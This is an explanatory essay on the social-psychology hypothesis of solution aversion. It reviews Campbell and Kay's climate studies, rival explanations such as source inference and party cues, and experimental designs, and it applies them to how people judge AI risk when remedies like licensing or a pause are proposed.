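# Solution aversion: how proposed remedies affect belief in a risk, and what this means for AI

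## What solution aversion claims

Solution aversion is the hypothesis in social psychology that people sometimes believe less in a problem, or think it less serious, because they dislike the remedy proposed for it. Most of the research concerns Americans and climate change, but psychologists have also tested the idea on air pollution, crime and COVID-19. It could matter for artificial intelligence too, since warnings about AI often come with calls for new laws.

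Suppose a person who favours low taxes and light regulation reads a forecast that the world will warm by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century. If the solution aversion hypothesis is right, this person will believe the forecast less when it comes with a proposal to restrict emissions than when the same forecast, from the same source, comes with a plan for the United States to profit by leading the world in green technology. The psychologists Campbell and Kay (2014) ran an experiment of this kind in *Solution Aversion*. According to Duke University's press statement on the paper, *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast when it came with regulation, compared with 55% when it came with a free-market remedy.

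### Where the idea comes from

Campbell and Kay coined the term "solution aversion". Earlier researchers had argued that people who reject climate science do so partly because they want it to be false. Campbell and Kay agreed, and asked what these people want to avoid. Some may be frightened by the problem itself and cope by denying that the planet is warming. But Campbell and Kay thought the source of the denial was often "fear of the specific solutions associated with that problem" (quoted in HuffPost, 2014). If people deny warming because they fear regulation, proposing a different remedy should make a large difference, whereas if they fear the warming itself, it should make little, at least when both remedies look equally able to deal with the warming.

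Both explanations are forms of motivated reasoning, which means letting what we want to be true affect how we judge evidence. *Tea Party Health Narratives and Belief Polarization*, a study of the American healthcare debate, describes how people seek out information that supports the conclusion they prefer, argue against information that contradicts it, and find the agreeable evidence more convincing. A reader who dreads a carbon tax looks harder for flaws in a climate forecast than a reader who doesn't, finds some because every forecast has a few, and ends up sincerely doubting it.

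People noticed the pattern before it had a name. The journalist Andrew Revkin reported in a 2009 column that the climate scientist Ken Caldeira worried about people presenting policy prescriptions as scientific conclusions. In 2011 Revkin complained that campaigners and some scientists kept mixing climate science with their favourite energy policies, sometimes in a single sentence, as Physics Today's *Journalists examine the "solution aversion" response to climate science* (2014) recounts.

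*The Second National Risk and Culture Study* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2007) examined how people's values affect their beliefs about danger. According to Reason's *The Culture War on Facts*, some of the 1,700 people surveyed read one of two newspaper stories about a study by climate experts. Both stories gave the same facts: the earth is warming, humans are causing it, and the damage will probably be dire if nobody acts. In one story the experts called for more antipollution regulation, and in the other they called for a revival of nuclear power. The researchers focused on two groups: individualists, who want people to run their own lives without collective interference, and hierarchs, who think that rights and duties should follow fixed social distinctions. Both groups were less inclined to dismiss the facts after the nuclear story than after the antipollution story.

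The study also had a control group that read neither story. Individualists and hierarchs who read the antipollution version were more skeptical of global warming than those in the control group. So reading an article with a lot of evidence for warming apparently reduced their belief in it, which is a stronger result than a difference between the two remedies' effects.

In *Fixing the Communications Failure*, Kahan (2010) argued that individualists resist evidence of climate change because they have come to assume that limits on industry are the main remedy. They would probably view the evidence more favourably if they knew that nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) were also possible responses. When Campbell and Kay published four years later, Campbell told *Physics Today* that their work "puts a label and framework around" a concept already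 present in the literature. Campbell saw their contribution as pulling the earlier work together and testing it in controlled experiments on several topics.

Kahan and Campbell differ in emphasis, though, and this affects how to read the experiments. Kahan stresses the group. He argues that accepting an unwelcome claim could alienate people from their friends, so they take their cues from their group. Campbell told VICE News that solution aversion is "about ideology not about party membership". Most of the climate research looks at free-market ideology, the belief that government should leave markets largely free of regulation. Researchers measure it by asking how far people agree with a set of statements about markets.

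A party cue, by contrast, is information about which party or leader holds a position, and followers may adopt the position whatever its content. A Republican who has heard Republican politicians mock climate forecasts may doubt the forecasts without having any view on carbon taxes. In the United States, solution aversion and party cues usually push people toward the same belief, which makes the two hard to separate outside an experiment. *Not My Pandemic*, a study of American opinion on COVID-19, proposes solution aversion as a source of political division in addition to cues from party leaders.

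The newest version of the hypothesis also covers people who welcome a remedy. Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, use the term "solution attraction" for the tendency to exaggerate a problem when the remedy suits one's politics. On this view, people who welcome a remedy may be as biased as those who hate it. Someone who has always wanted the government to control large technology companies could overrate the danger from AI for the same kind of reason that a supporter of free markets underrates it. Kafka and colleagues also predicted that an issue on which left and right start out agreeing should divide them once somebody attaches a liberal or a conservative remedy to it, and they found such divisions in four experiments.

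### Four judgments that people confuse

When someone objects to a policy against some danger, the objection may rest on any of four judgments:

1. Whether the problem is real.
2. Whether it is serious, meaning how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.
3. Whether this remedy would work.
4. Whether this remedy is acceptable, given what it costs and whose freedom it limits.

The judgments about reality and seriousness make up a person's risk belief, and the other two are about the remedy. Solution aversion is the claim that a person who finds a remedy unacceptable will, for that reason, lower their risk belief. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Resist Advice on How to Behave in the Pandemic*, Campbell defined the phenomenon more loosely, as a tendency to "resist or deny" a problem when one dislikes the solution. Resisting is broader than disbelieving, since a man who refuses to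 stay at home during an epidemic may be quite sure that the virus is deadly.

The main examples below are three remedies for AI risk: licensing, a pause and state control. Under licensing, private companies stay in charge of the work but need government permission to build or release certain AI systems, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. A pause temporarily stops everyone it covers from developing AI systems above some level of capability. Under state control, the government owns or directly commands advanced AI development, or the computing power it needs, and private companies no longer make the decisions. A person with a strong free-market ideology has some reason to dislike all three.

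Suppose a software developer opposes a proposed AI licensing law. She thinks there is a real chance that a future AI system will help somebody build a biological weapon, with catastrophic results. But she expects the law to leave foreign developers untouched, and she thinks it would hand the market to the few companies that can afford the paperwork. This is not solution aversion, because her objections to the law don't make her doubt the risk. Anyone who inferred from her opposition that she was "in denial" about AI would be wrong.

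A second developer opposes the same law and also thinks the danger is science fiction. This looks more like solution aversion, but he may have looked into the danger first, found the arguments weak, and concluded that a law against an imaginary threat would waste money. In that case his belief about the risk shaped his view of the law, while the hypothesis requires the reverse. To call it solution aversion, we would have to know that he would have believed in the danger more if he had first heard of it alongside a remedy he liked, such as a prize for private companies that make AI systems safer. We can't tell that from his current opinions alone.

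The same confusion can occur in research. Lauderdale and Blumenau, in *Polarization over the priority of political problems*, point out that voters may disagree about which problems most need attention because they differ over how bad a problem is for each person it affects, how common it is, or whether government action could solve it. A survey question about priority doesn't separate these reasons. The 2025 experiments therefore call for some caution, because Kafka and colleagues studied how important or concerning people find an issue and how much attention or priority they think it deserves. A participant who calls an issue a low priority may have stopped believing in the problem, or she may have concluded that the one remedy on offer won't work and that the government should spend its time on something else.

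### Why the remedy should make no difference

How far temperatures rise depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and how the climate responds. The unpleasantness of a carbon tax affects neither. Similarly, whether an AI system can find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software depends on the system and the software, and the answer is the same whether the proposed response is a voluntary standard or nationalization. Campbell said in Duke University's statement that, logically, the proposed solution should not influence belief in the problem, but it does. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell added.

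The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered an analogy in *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014). A patient who is prescribed a year of grueling treatment may well question the diagnosis and ask for a second opinion, but if the doctor says a pill will cure the same illness, the patient may just take it.

The analogy is good, but it makes the patient look less reasonable than he is. A false diagnosis does little harm if the treatment is a pill and a lot if it is a year of misery, so it makes sense to demand more evidence before starting the harsh treatment. This is a decision about when to act. The patient can think himself 80% likely to be ill in both cases, yet take the pill at once and want another test before the year of treatment. He makes a mistake only if the prospect of the treatment lowers his 80% estimate. When an experimenter asks people whether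 they are "convinced" by a forecast, their answers may reflect both this mistake and a reasonable demand for more evidence before acting.

A remedy can also carry information about the speaker. If an activist who has campaigned for twenty years to rein in technology companies warns of a new danger and proposes the same remedy, a listener may sensibly discount the warning without any wishful thinking. So people who believe in a risk less after hearing an unwelcome remedy have not necessarily reasoned badly.

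### What would count for and against the hypothesis

The best evidence for solution aversion would come from an experiment that randomly assigns people to read the same description of a problem, from the same source, with different remedies. The researchers would then ask about belief in the risk separately from support for the policy. They would also need to specify that the question is about what happens if nobody acts, because a reader who expects an emissions law to pass and work could rationally predict less warming. If the hypothesis is right, belief in the risk should fall among people who dislike the remedy, and fall most among those who dislike it most. The experiment also needs a group that reads about no remedy, because otherwise a difference in belief between readers of a regulatory version and a free-market version could mean either that regulation lowered belief in the risk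 or that the free-market plan raised it.

Solution aversion should also occur across the political spectrum, with both liberals and conservatives believing less in a risk when they dislike the proposed remedy. Kay said in Duke's statement that the idea lets researchers predict who will deny each problem as well as which problems people will deny. If only conservatives responded this way, something about conservatives would explain the results better than a general aversion to unwelcome solutions.

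Several results would count against the hypothesis. The clearest would be no difference in belief in a sample large enough to detect one. If belief dropped equally among people who like the remedy and people who dislike it, that would point to another cause, perhaps that any talk of policy makes a scientific claim sound less scientific. If the drop depended on a proposal's party label and not its content, party cues would be the better explanation. If the drop disappeared once readers learned that the speaker had nothing to gain from the remedy, they had probably been judging the speaker. Surveys that only find free-market believers to be more skeptical of climate change cannot settle the matter, because all of these explanations predict that result.

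Some recent evidence casts indirect doubt on solution aversion. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Campbell and Kay, tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. The journal had accepted their plan in advance. Six of the messages shifted several environmental attitudes by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little between the parties. This counts somewhat against any theory that predicts the right message will work especially well on one political group. The study measured general attitudes and behaviour, so it doesn't refute a claim about belief in a specific forecast. But it does suggest that a 33-point gap between two remedies, found in an experiment with fewer than 200 participants, needs to be replicated with a much larger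 sample.

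## Why a remedy could change belief in a risk

Even if a much larger study confirmed that Republicans believe a warming forecast less when it comes with regulation, we still wouldn't know why. They may reject the forecast because accepting it would commit them to a policy they hate. They may distrust the sort of person who proposes regulation. Or they may take the proposal as a sign that global warming is a Democratic cause, and side with their own party. Only the first of these is solution aversion. The other two can lower belief just as much in people who have no strong feelings about the remedy.

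### Motivated disbelief

Suppose someone who dislikes licensing reads that AI systems may soon help amateurs build biological weapons. She sees that if this is true, the case for licensing is strong, and she finds that thought unpleasant. She would feel better if she decided the danger was small. But she has read the evidence, and believing something far from it takes effort, so she settles on a belief somewhere between what the evidence supports and what she would like to be true.

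A small model makes this more precise. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let p be the probability of danger that the evidence supports, and b the probability she ends up believing. Let c be her discomfort at a remedy that the danger would justify, and k the strain of departing from the evidence. She picks the b that makes this total as small as possible:

bc + (k/2)(b − p)²

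The term bc grows as she believes more in the danger, because the belief is what would oblige her to accept the remedy. The other term grows with the square of her distance from the evidence, so a small departure costs almost nothing and a large one costs a lot. Setting the derivative, c + k(b − p), to zero gives:

b = p − c/k

Say the evidence supports a probability of 0.4, and k is 2. If she strongly dislikes the remedy (c = 0.5), she ends up believing 0.15. If the remedy is mild (c = 0.1), she believes 0.35, which is 20 percentage points higher on the same evidence. Even when she strongly dislikes the remedy, she doesn't go to zero, because denying the danger outright would be too much of a strain. In that case, her total discomfort is 0.20 if she accepts the evidence, 0.16 if she denies the danger, and about 0.14 if she believes 0.15.

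Economists have used models like this for at least two decades. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) models people as choosing a belief by weighing the benefit of thinking that things are good against their wish to be accurate. It traces this approach to work by Bénabou and Tirole in 2002. In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) compares motivated reasoning to an unconscious version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what one stands to gain. Accepting these models doesn't require believing that people actually do this calculation or notice themselves doing anything like it.

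The best argument for motivated disbelief is that people often suffer little harm from being wrong about a public risk. A driver who convinces himself that his brakes are fine may die as a result. But a voter who convinces herself that AI is harmless changes almost nothing, because her opinion alone won't decide whether a government regulates AI or whether the danger is real. Believing in the danger, however, would upset her every time the subject came up. We should therefore expect more wishful thinking about distant public dangers than about dangers that people can do something about themselves.

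If c is negative, meaning she would welcome the remedy, the same formula gives a belief higher than the evidence supports. With c = −0.2, her belief is 0.5. Kafka and colleagues describe this as "solution attraction."

The illustration is too simple in at least one respect. When the probability supported by the evidence rises by 10 points, her belief usually rises by 10 points too, however much she dislikes the remedy. In *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2022) built a model in which voters with different preferences hold different beliefs and also respond less to what a politician achieves. The illustration reproduces this weaker response only when the evidence supports a low probability. With c = 0.5 and k = 2, her belief in the danger stays at zero until the evidence supports a probability above 0.25.

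A more serious objection is that she could more easily accept the danger and deny that licensing would help. That would remove the discomfort without her having to dispute the evidence about AI, and the evidence about how well a law would work is usually much weaker and easier to dismiss. Motivated disbelief in the danger therefore requires that she find it hard to accept the danger without also accepting the remedy.

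### Source inference

Source inference means discounting a warning because the person giving it would want the remedy even if there were no danger. An example is discounting a warning from an activist who has campaigned for twenty years to rein in technology companies. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the discount.

If 20 of 100 possible dangers are real, a listener who knows nothing else gives each a probability of 0.2. If a speaker with no stake in the matter warns about 90% of the real dangers and 10% of the imaginary ones, the speaker gives 18 true warnings and 8 false ones. Hearing a warning therefore raises the listener's probability that the danger is real from 0.2 to 18/26, or 0.69.

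Now suppose the speaker has wanted to license technology companies for years and sees each danger as a chance to get it done. The speaker still warns about real dangers with probability 0.9, but also warns about imaginary ones with probability 0.7. That makes 18 true warnings and 56 false ones, so the listener's belief should rise only to 18 out of 74, or 0.24. The listener should therefore respond differently to the two speakers, even if they use the same words.

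Listeners who support licensing have the same reason to discount the activist's warning as listeners who oppose licensing. If only the opponents discount it, either they know something about the activist that the supporters don't, or at least one group is reasoning badly.

Source inference can also look like denial. Suppose a man hears the warning, assumes the speaker is a neutral scientist, and comes to think the danger is 69% likely. A month later he learns that the scientist was campaigning for licensing long before anybody worried about this danger. His belief should fall to 24%. He has learned nothing new about AI, so a friend who saw only the 45-point drop might well accuse him of refusing to face the danger.

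But even the activist's warning raises belief a little, from 0.20 to 0.24, and it always will as long as the activist is at all more likely to warn when the danger is real. So distrust of a speaker can make a warning nearly worthless as evidence without making it count against the danger. In the experiment by Braman, Kahan and colleagues, however, the antipollution story left some readers more skeptical than people who read no story. Source inference alone could explain this only if the story also made readers distrust warnings they had heard earlier, which is possible but is an extra assumption.

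Conversely, a warning is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who dislikes the remedy. Suppose a lifelong opponent of regulation warns about 12 of the 20 real dangers and only 2 of the 80 imaginary ones. A warning from this opponent should raise the listener's belief that the danger is real to 12 out of 14, or 0.86. That is higher than after a warning from the disinterested speaker, even though the opponent misses more of the real dangers.

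Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) modelled a political version of this in *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?* The title refers to Richard Nixon, the committed anticommunist American president who opened relations with communist China. In the model, the governing party knows something voters don't, such as how likely a neighbouring country is to keep the peace in return for land, and voters see only what the party proposes. If a hawkish party proposes keeping the land, voters can't tell whether the facts or its own preferences explain the proposal. But if it proposes giving the land up, its preferences are a poor explanation, so voters conclude that there is probably a real chance of peace. The paper's example is Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister who returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt after years of opposing such deals.

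One result is that right-wing parties are more likely to carry out moderate right-wing policies, while left-wing parties are more likely to carry out extreme right-wing ones. In the published version, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) make the general point that popular support depends on the combination of policy and policymaker. They don't think an unlikely sponsor is always necessary, and they mention Margaret Thatcher's privatizations as a counterexample. The proposal also has to commit the party to something. A person who merely claims to dislike regulation before calling for it gives listeners much less evidence.

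It can be hard to tell whether someone is speaking against their own interest. An AI company that asks the government to license its products seems to be, but listeners may suspect that licensing would keep out its competitors. Accusations of hidden motives like this are common in arguments about AI policy.

### Party cues

People can also infer from a remedy which political side is concerned about a risk. Many Americans would recognise a carbon tax as a Democratic idea even if no Democrat were mentioned. A Republican who hears a climate forecast together with a proposal for a carbon tax may conclude that worrying about the climate is something Democrats do, and adopt what she takes to be the Republican view of the forecast.

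Following a party's view can be sensible. Few people have time to study climate science, and if a voter has found a party's judgment sound on matters she understands, she has some reason to follow it on matters she doesn't. It can also help people stay on good terms with friends, as Kahan argues. In that case the illustrative model still works, but c stands for the discomfort of disagreeing with one's group rather than anything the remedy would cost or forbid.

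Rekker (2021), in *The nature and origins of political polarization over science*, adds that individual psychology doesn't fully explain why people reject scientific findings. Some people ignore a finding because it clashes with their political identity. Others disbelieve it because the party or ideology they support openly disputes it. To explain the second group, we need to know why the party took that position, and an experiment on individual readers can't tell us.

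Political scientists disagree about how much bias is involved in following a party. Leeper and Slothuus (2014), in *Political Parties, Motivated Reasoning, and Public Opinion Formation*, think motivated reasoning is the best framework for understanding how parties influence opinion. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found that parties had a strong influence without motivated reasoning. They used real American ballot propositions with supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could show participants different endorsements without deceiving them. An endorsement from the participant's own party changed voting intentions more than twice as much as an argument for the proposition did.

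The researchers also varied whether participants saw the endorsement before or after the arguments. An early endorsement did not have a larger effect than a late one, as it should have if people dismissed opposing arguments because they wanted their party to be right. Participants apparently treated the endorsement as one more piece of information, and gave it a lot of weight. They were judging propositions such as whether to abolish a county treasurer's office, so the result may not carry over to a frightening risk. But it does show that a party cue can have a strong effect without making people misread the other evidence.

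### Why the same data can fit more than one explanation

Under source inference, the listener who hears the activist's warning ends up at 24% because he thought the activist would probably have warned anyway. But a motivated reasoner could arrive at the same number. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) describes such a person as acting as if he had received an additional signal that favours what he wants to believe. If he fully trusts the activist, the warning puts him at 69%. If he then acts as if he had also seen evidence that is seven times as likely to turn up if the danger is imaginary as if it is real, he drops to 24%. No such evidence exists, but an experimenter who records only his belief before and after the warning can't tell the two explanations apart.

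Researchers call this problem observational equivalence. We can't tell whether someone has updated correctly unless we know how they interpret the information, including what they think of the person providing it. According to Little and Nunnari, psychologists have recognised the problem since at least 1993, and James Druckman and Mary McGrath discussed it in a 2019 review of motivated reasoning about climate change. Andrew Little has since formalised the problem.

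Prior beliefs cause the same problem. If a stranger tells you something that contradicts most of what you believe about a subject, it may be more reasonable to conclude that the stranger is unreliable than that you have been mostly wrong. *Reasoning about climate change* therefore argues that if a link between political identity and people's judgments disappears once researchers account for prior beliefs, the link isn't evidence of political motivation. Its disappearance isn't evidence against political motivation either, because political identity may have shaped the prior beliefs.

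Even an experiment that changes only the remedy may not isolate solution aversion. Rekker describes one in which right-wing participants gave more credit to evidence of human-caused climate change after reading that a new technology had made emissions rules unnecessary, while left-wing participants gave it less. This looks like solution aversion on the right, and perhaps solution attraction on the left. But right-wing participants may also have thought that evidence presented without a demand for regulation was less likely to come from a campaigner, or that climate change no longer sounded like a Democratic issue.

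The mechanisms can also reinforce each other. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) shows how wanting to reach one conclusion can distort beliefs connected with it, such as how good or how biased a newspaper is. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) likewise models people whose preferences change how they interpret evidence. So a man who hates licensing may decide that the activist would raise a false alarm nine times out of ten, when a fair estimate would be seven. He may then apply Bayes' rule correctly, but to an estimate distorted by his dislike of licensing.

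### Designs that can separate them

Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that experimenters have to manipulate people's motives instead of just comparing people who already have different ones. Assigning remedies at random does this, but changing the remedy also changes what readers learn about the speaker.

Having the same speaker propose different remedies only partly controls for what readers infer about the speaker, because a scientist who calls for a licensing agency reveals different politics from one who calls for prizes for safer AI systems, even if both have the same name and job. It would be better to tell all readers beforehand that the scientist has no stake in any policy, and then have somebody else, such as a legislative committee, choose the remedy. If readers believe this, source inference predicts that the remedy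 won't affect belief in the risk, while motivated disbelief predicts the same gap as before, because the licensing agency is just as unpleasant whoever proposes it.

Paying people for accurate answers would also help. In the illustrative model, payment raises k. If k goes from 2 to 4, beliefs under the hated and the mild remedy move from 0.15 and 0.35 to 0.275 and 0.375, and the gap shrinks by half. A listener who discounts an activist is already trying to be accurate, so payment shouldn't change his answer much. But payment may also discourage people from supporting their side with answers they don't believe, so a smaller gap wouldn't prove that anyone had sincerely deceived themselves. Researchers also couldn't pay out on a forecast for the end of the century, or on a catastrophe, in time to be useful, so they would have to ask about something they can check sooner.

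Researchers could also ask readers whether they think the speaker would want the remedy even without the danger. If belief falls only among those who answer yes, source inference looks more likely. But Little's work on related beliefs implies that readers may have become suspicious because they disliked the conclusion. Randomly assigning information about the speaker's motives is therefore safer than measuring suspicion afterwards.

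*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) describes an experiment that controls for real differences in knowledge. Participants first answered a factual question with a number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying that the truth was higher or lower than their guess, and judged whether its source was truthful. Because they thought both directions equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about the source's truthfulness. They still tended to trust messages that pointed in their preferred political direction, on topics including climate change and crime. The design also rules out some other explanations, such as a general tendency to favour existing beliefs.

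This is good evidence that people engage in motivated reasoning about climate change. It doesn't show that remedies cause it, because Thaler compared people with different politics. A researcher could test whether they do by randomly attaching a remedy to each question and seeing whether people then trusted bad news less.

Another option is to change the order of the information, since a person who follows Bayes' rule should reach the same belief whether the remedy comes before or after the evidence. In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari assigned people to argue for or against a ballot proposition. People arguing for it were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against it when they learned their side only after reading the information, and nearly 12% more likely when they knew their side from the start. So people seem to read evidence differently once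 they know which side they have to argue. Little and Nunnari speculate that motivated reasoning may be more of a problem among politicians and activists than among ordinary voters.

Finding no order effect wouldn't rule out wishful thinking in everyone. The woman in the illustrative model would show no order effect, because her final belief depends only on the evidence, the remedy and the strain, whichever she hears about first. The test detects people who misread the evidence as it comes in, but not those who read it fairly and then bias their conclusion.

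Accepting the danger but rejecting the remedy is the easier response, and it needs to be checked for separately. In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) gave some people a fact relevant to a political opinion and asked for their opinion. Others got the same fact as a hypothetical and said what they would think if it were true. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their opinions less in response to the real fact, particularly when it was unfavourable to their views. Someone might sincerely promise to support licensing if AI turned out to be dangerous, learn that it is, and oppose licensing anyway, even though her belief in the risk never fell.

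The table shows what each mechanism predicts when it operates alone. "Gap" means the difference in belief in the risk between people who hear about an unwelcome remedy and people who hear about a welcome one.

| Situation | Motivated disbelief | Source inference | Party cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose belief changes | People who dislike the remedy, and most among those who dislike it most | Anyone who thinks the speaker wanted the remedy anyway, including people who like it | Party supporters, each toward their own party's position |
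| The speaker is a known opponent of the unwelcome remedy | Gap remains | Gap reverses, because the warning becomes more credible | Depends on the speaker's party |
| Someone else picks the remedy after a neutral speaker gives the warning | Gap remains | No gap | Gap only if the remedy or its sponsor suggests a party |
| The party label changes but the remedy doesn't | No change in belief | Change only if the label casts doubt on the speaker's motives | Belief follows the label |
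| Researchers pay for accuracy | Gap shrinks | Gap remains | Gap shrinks if people were showing loyalty, and remains if they trust their party's judgment |
| Belief compared with people who heard no warning | Can be lower | Not lower, unless listeners also discount earlier warnings | Can be lower |

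## The four original studies

Campbell and Kay published one correlational study and three experiments, all on small samples of Americans. In each experiment, participants read about the same problem and a randomly assigned remedy, then say how real or serious the problem is. This design can show that a remedy affects belief, but not whether the cause is motivated disbelief, source inference or a party cue.

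### Study 1: economic fears and climate belief

In the first study, 189 people answered questions about climate change and politics. About 60% of Republicans accepted an estimate of future warming, compared with 81% of Democrats. NeuroLogica Blog's *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* (2014) quotes the other results. Republicans thought it less likely than Democrats did that humans were causing climate change (an average of 4.83 against 6.49). They also expected the remedies to be worse for the economy (−0.42 against 0.55, where lower numbers mean more harm) and scored higher on free-market ideology (82 against 59).

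Campbell and Kay then ran a mediation analysis to test whether expected economic harm could account for the link between party and climate skepticism. If Republicans doubt climate science partly because they expect the remedies to hurt the economy, then Republicans and Democrats who expect the same harm should disagree less about the science. The data fitted this pattern.

But the same pattern would appear if people's beliefs about the climate shaped their economic forecasts, rather than the reverse. A person who thinks the planet isn't warming will see a carbon tax as a cost with no benefit. Someone who expects severe warming may think the same tax is good for the economy, because floods and failed harvests are expensive.

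Expected economic harm could explain at most about half of the gap between the parties on human causation. The parties differed by 1.66 points on human causation and by 0.97 points on economic harm. Within each party, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) was at most 1.54 for human causation and about 1.8 for economic harm. Even if the two answers were perfectly correlated within each party, one point of expected harm would go with at most about 0.86 points of doubt about human causation (1.54/1.8). Multiplying 0.86 by the 0.97-point difference in expected harm gives 0.83, which is half of the 1.66-point gap. With a more realistic correlation of 0.3, expected harm would account for about 15% of the gap.

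This doesn't contradict Campbell and Kay, who claim in their abstract only that Republican skepticism "may be partly attributable" to a conflict between values and remedies. But it means other causes, such as what people hear from their party, could explain much of the skepticism. To find out whether remedies change beliefs at all, the researchers had to assign the remedies themselves.

### Study 2: emissions rules or green profits

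The second study, the best known of the four, had 121 participants, 81 Democrats and 40 Republicans. They all read that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, expected 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit of warming this century and held humans responsible. Each also read one of two speeches. One proposed restrictions on emissions, and the other proposed that the United States make money by leading the world in green technology.

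Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about restrictions expected at least as much warming as the forecast, compared with 55% of those who read about green technology. Among Democrats, the remedy made no significant difference. This roughly fits the hypothesis, since most Democrats have little reason to dislike either plan. However, the Democratic result is not very precise. If about 80% of Democrats agreed in each of two equal groups, the 95% interval for the difference would be about plus or minus 18 points.

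### The misreported percentages

Some accounts of Study 2 give different numbers. Sunstein's column in the Bangor Daily News reports that 17% of Republicans agreed with the climate panel after reading about regulation and 64% after reading about green technology. Those percentages come from the study, but they measure belief that warming is real, caused by humans and fixable. The figures for agreement with the panel's forecast are 22% and 55%, as Duke University's statement reports. Sunstein also says the experiment had "a large number of participants", but it included only 40 Republicans.

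The mix-up matters because people who judge whether warming is "fixable" are partly judging the remedy. Suppose a Republican accepts that humans are warming the planet, reads a speech about emissions rules, and thinks the rules would achieve nothing. He may doubt that warming is fixable, which could lower his group's score even though he believes in the risk as much as before. He might be more hopeful after reading the speech about green technology.

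A climate skeptic who wrote to Steven Novella of NeuroLogica Blog ran these judgments together in much the same way, listing three propositions: that the earth is warming, that carbon dioxide causes the warming, and that the warming is an imminent threat that somebody must counter. The skeptic said that most skeptics accept the first, quibble with the second and reject the third, on the grounds that any action would be useless or harmful. But a useless policy is no reason to think the threat is small. A survey question that covers all of this at once can't show which part people reject.

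### How uncertain the gap is

Of the 40 Republicans, 18 must have read the speech about regulation and 22 the speech about green technology. No other split gives the reported percentages after rounding, which were 22% and 55% on one measure and 17% and 64% on the other.

| Republicans in Study 2 | Regulation speech (18 people) | Green-technology speech (22 people) | Gap in percentage points | Rough 95% interval |
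|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected at least the forecast warming | 4 (22%) | 12 (55%) | 32 | 4 to 61 |
| Believed warming real, human-caused and fixable | 3 (17%) | 14 (64%) | 47 | 21 to 73 |

The numbers of people give a gap of 32 points on the forecast, while subtracting the rounded percentages gives 33. To find the interval, we first need the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample by luck:

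√(0.545 × 0.455/22 + 0.222 × 0.778/18) = √(0.0113 + 0.0096) = 0.144

The standard error is 14.4 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 28.3 points, on each side of the 32.3-point estimate, so it runs from about 4 to 61 points.

So the data are compatible with both a small effect and a very large one. If one more of the 18 people who read about regulation had accepted the forecast, the interval would have included zero. The approximation behind the interval is also unreliable with so few people. Fisher's exact test, which avoids it, gives a p-value of 0.054, meaning that if the remedy made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this unusual about 5.4% of the time. An ordinary chi-squared test on the same numbers gives 3.8%. The conventional cutoff is 5%, so whether the result counts as statistically significant depends on the choice of test.

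Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. If the true gap were 15 points, an experiment of this size would reach significance less than one time in five, and only when chance raised the observed gap to about 28 points or more. Since journals prefer significant results, readers would mostly see these overestimates. The remedy may well have a real effect on Republicans that is much smaller than 33 points.

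The gap on the other measure is larger, and its interval is well above zero. But that measure includes "fixable", so it is weaker evidence about risk belief.

### What else differed between the groups

Study 2 had no group that read the forecast without a remedy, so the gap can't show whether regulation lowered belief, the green-technology plan raised it, or both. If regulation lowers belief, a scientist could avoid this by leaving policy out of the forecast. If the green-technology plan raises belief, leaving policy out wouldn't help, and the scientist would have to mention a remedy that Republicans like.

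In Study 1, where the researchers assigned no remedies, 60% of Republicans accepted the warming estimate. That is close to the 55% who accepted the forecast with green technology and far above the 22% who accepted it with regulation, so perhaps the gap between the two remedies arose mostly because regulation lowered belief. But Study 1 had different participants, and the samples were small. The 2007 newspaper experiment by Braman, Kahan and colleagues provides better evidence because it had a control group. It found that the antipollution story lowered belief.

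The two speeches also differed in mood, since restrictions on emissions sound like a sacrifice and leading the world in green technology sounds like an opportunity. Republicans who read about green technology may have found the forecast easier to accept because they felt more hopeful. It is unclear whether hope has this effect. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, note that psychologists disagree about whether combining frightening consequences with possible solutions raises or lowers belief.

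Rode and Ditto (2021), in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, review mixed results on optimistic messages about climate change. A 2011 study by Feinberg and Willer found that such messages reduced skepticism among people inclined to defend the existing social system, who tend to be conservative. If that is right, optimism could produce a gap among Republicans and little change among Democrats, even if nobody cared about regulation. But in 2016 research by Hornsey, Fielding and colleagues, an optimistic message made people more hopeful and less likely to see climate change as risky. That effect would have made the gap in Study 2 smaller.

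An experimenter could separate the effect of a speech's tone from the effect of its policy by adding two more speeches. One could promise that emissions rules will create prosperous new industries, and the other could warn that private firms face years of painful investment before green technology pays off. If Republicans still believed the forecast less after the optimistic speech about regulation than after the gloomy one about the market, optimism couldn't explain the difference.

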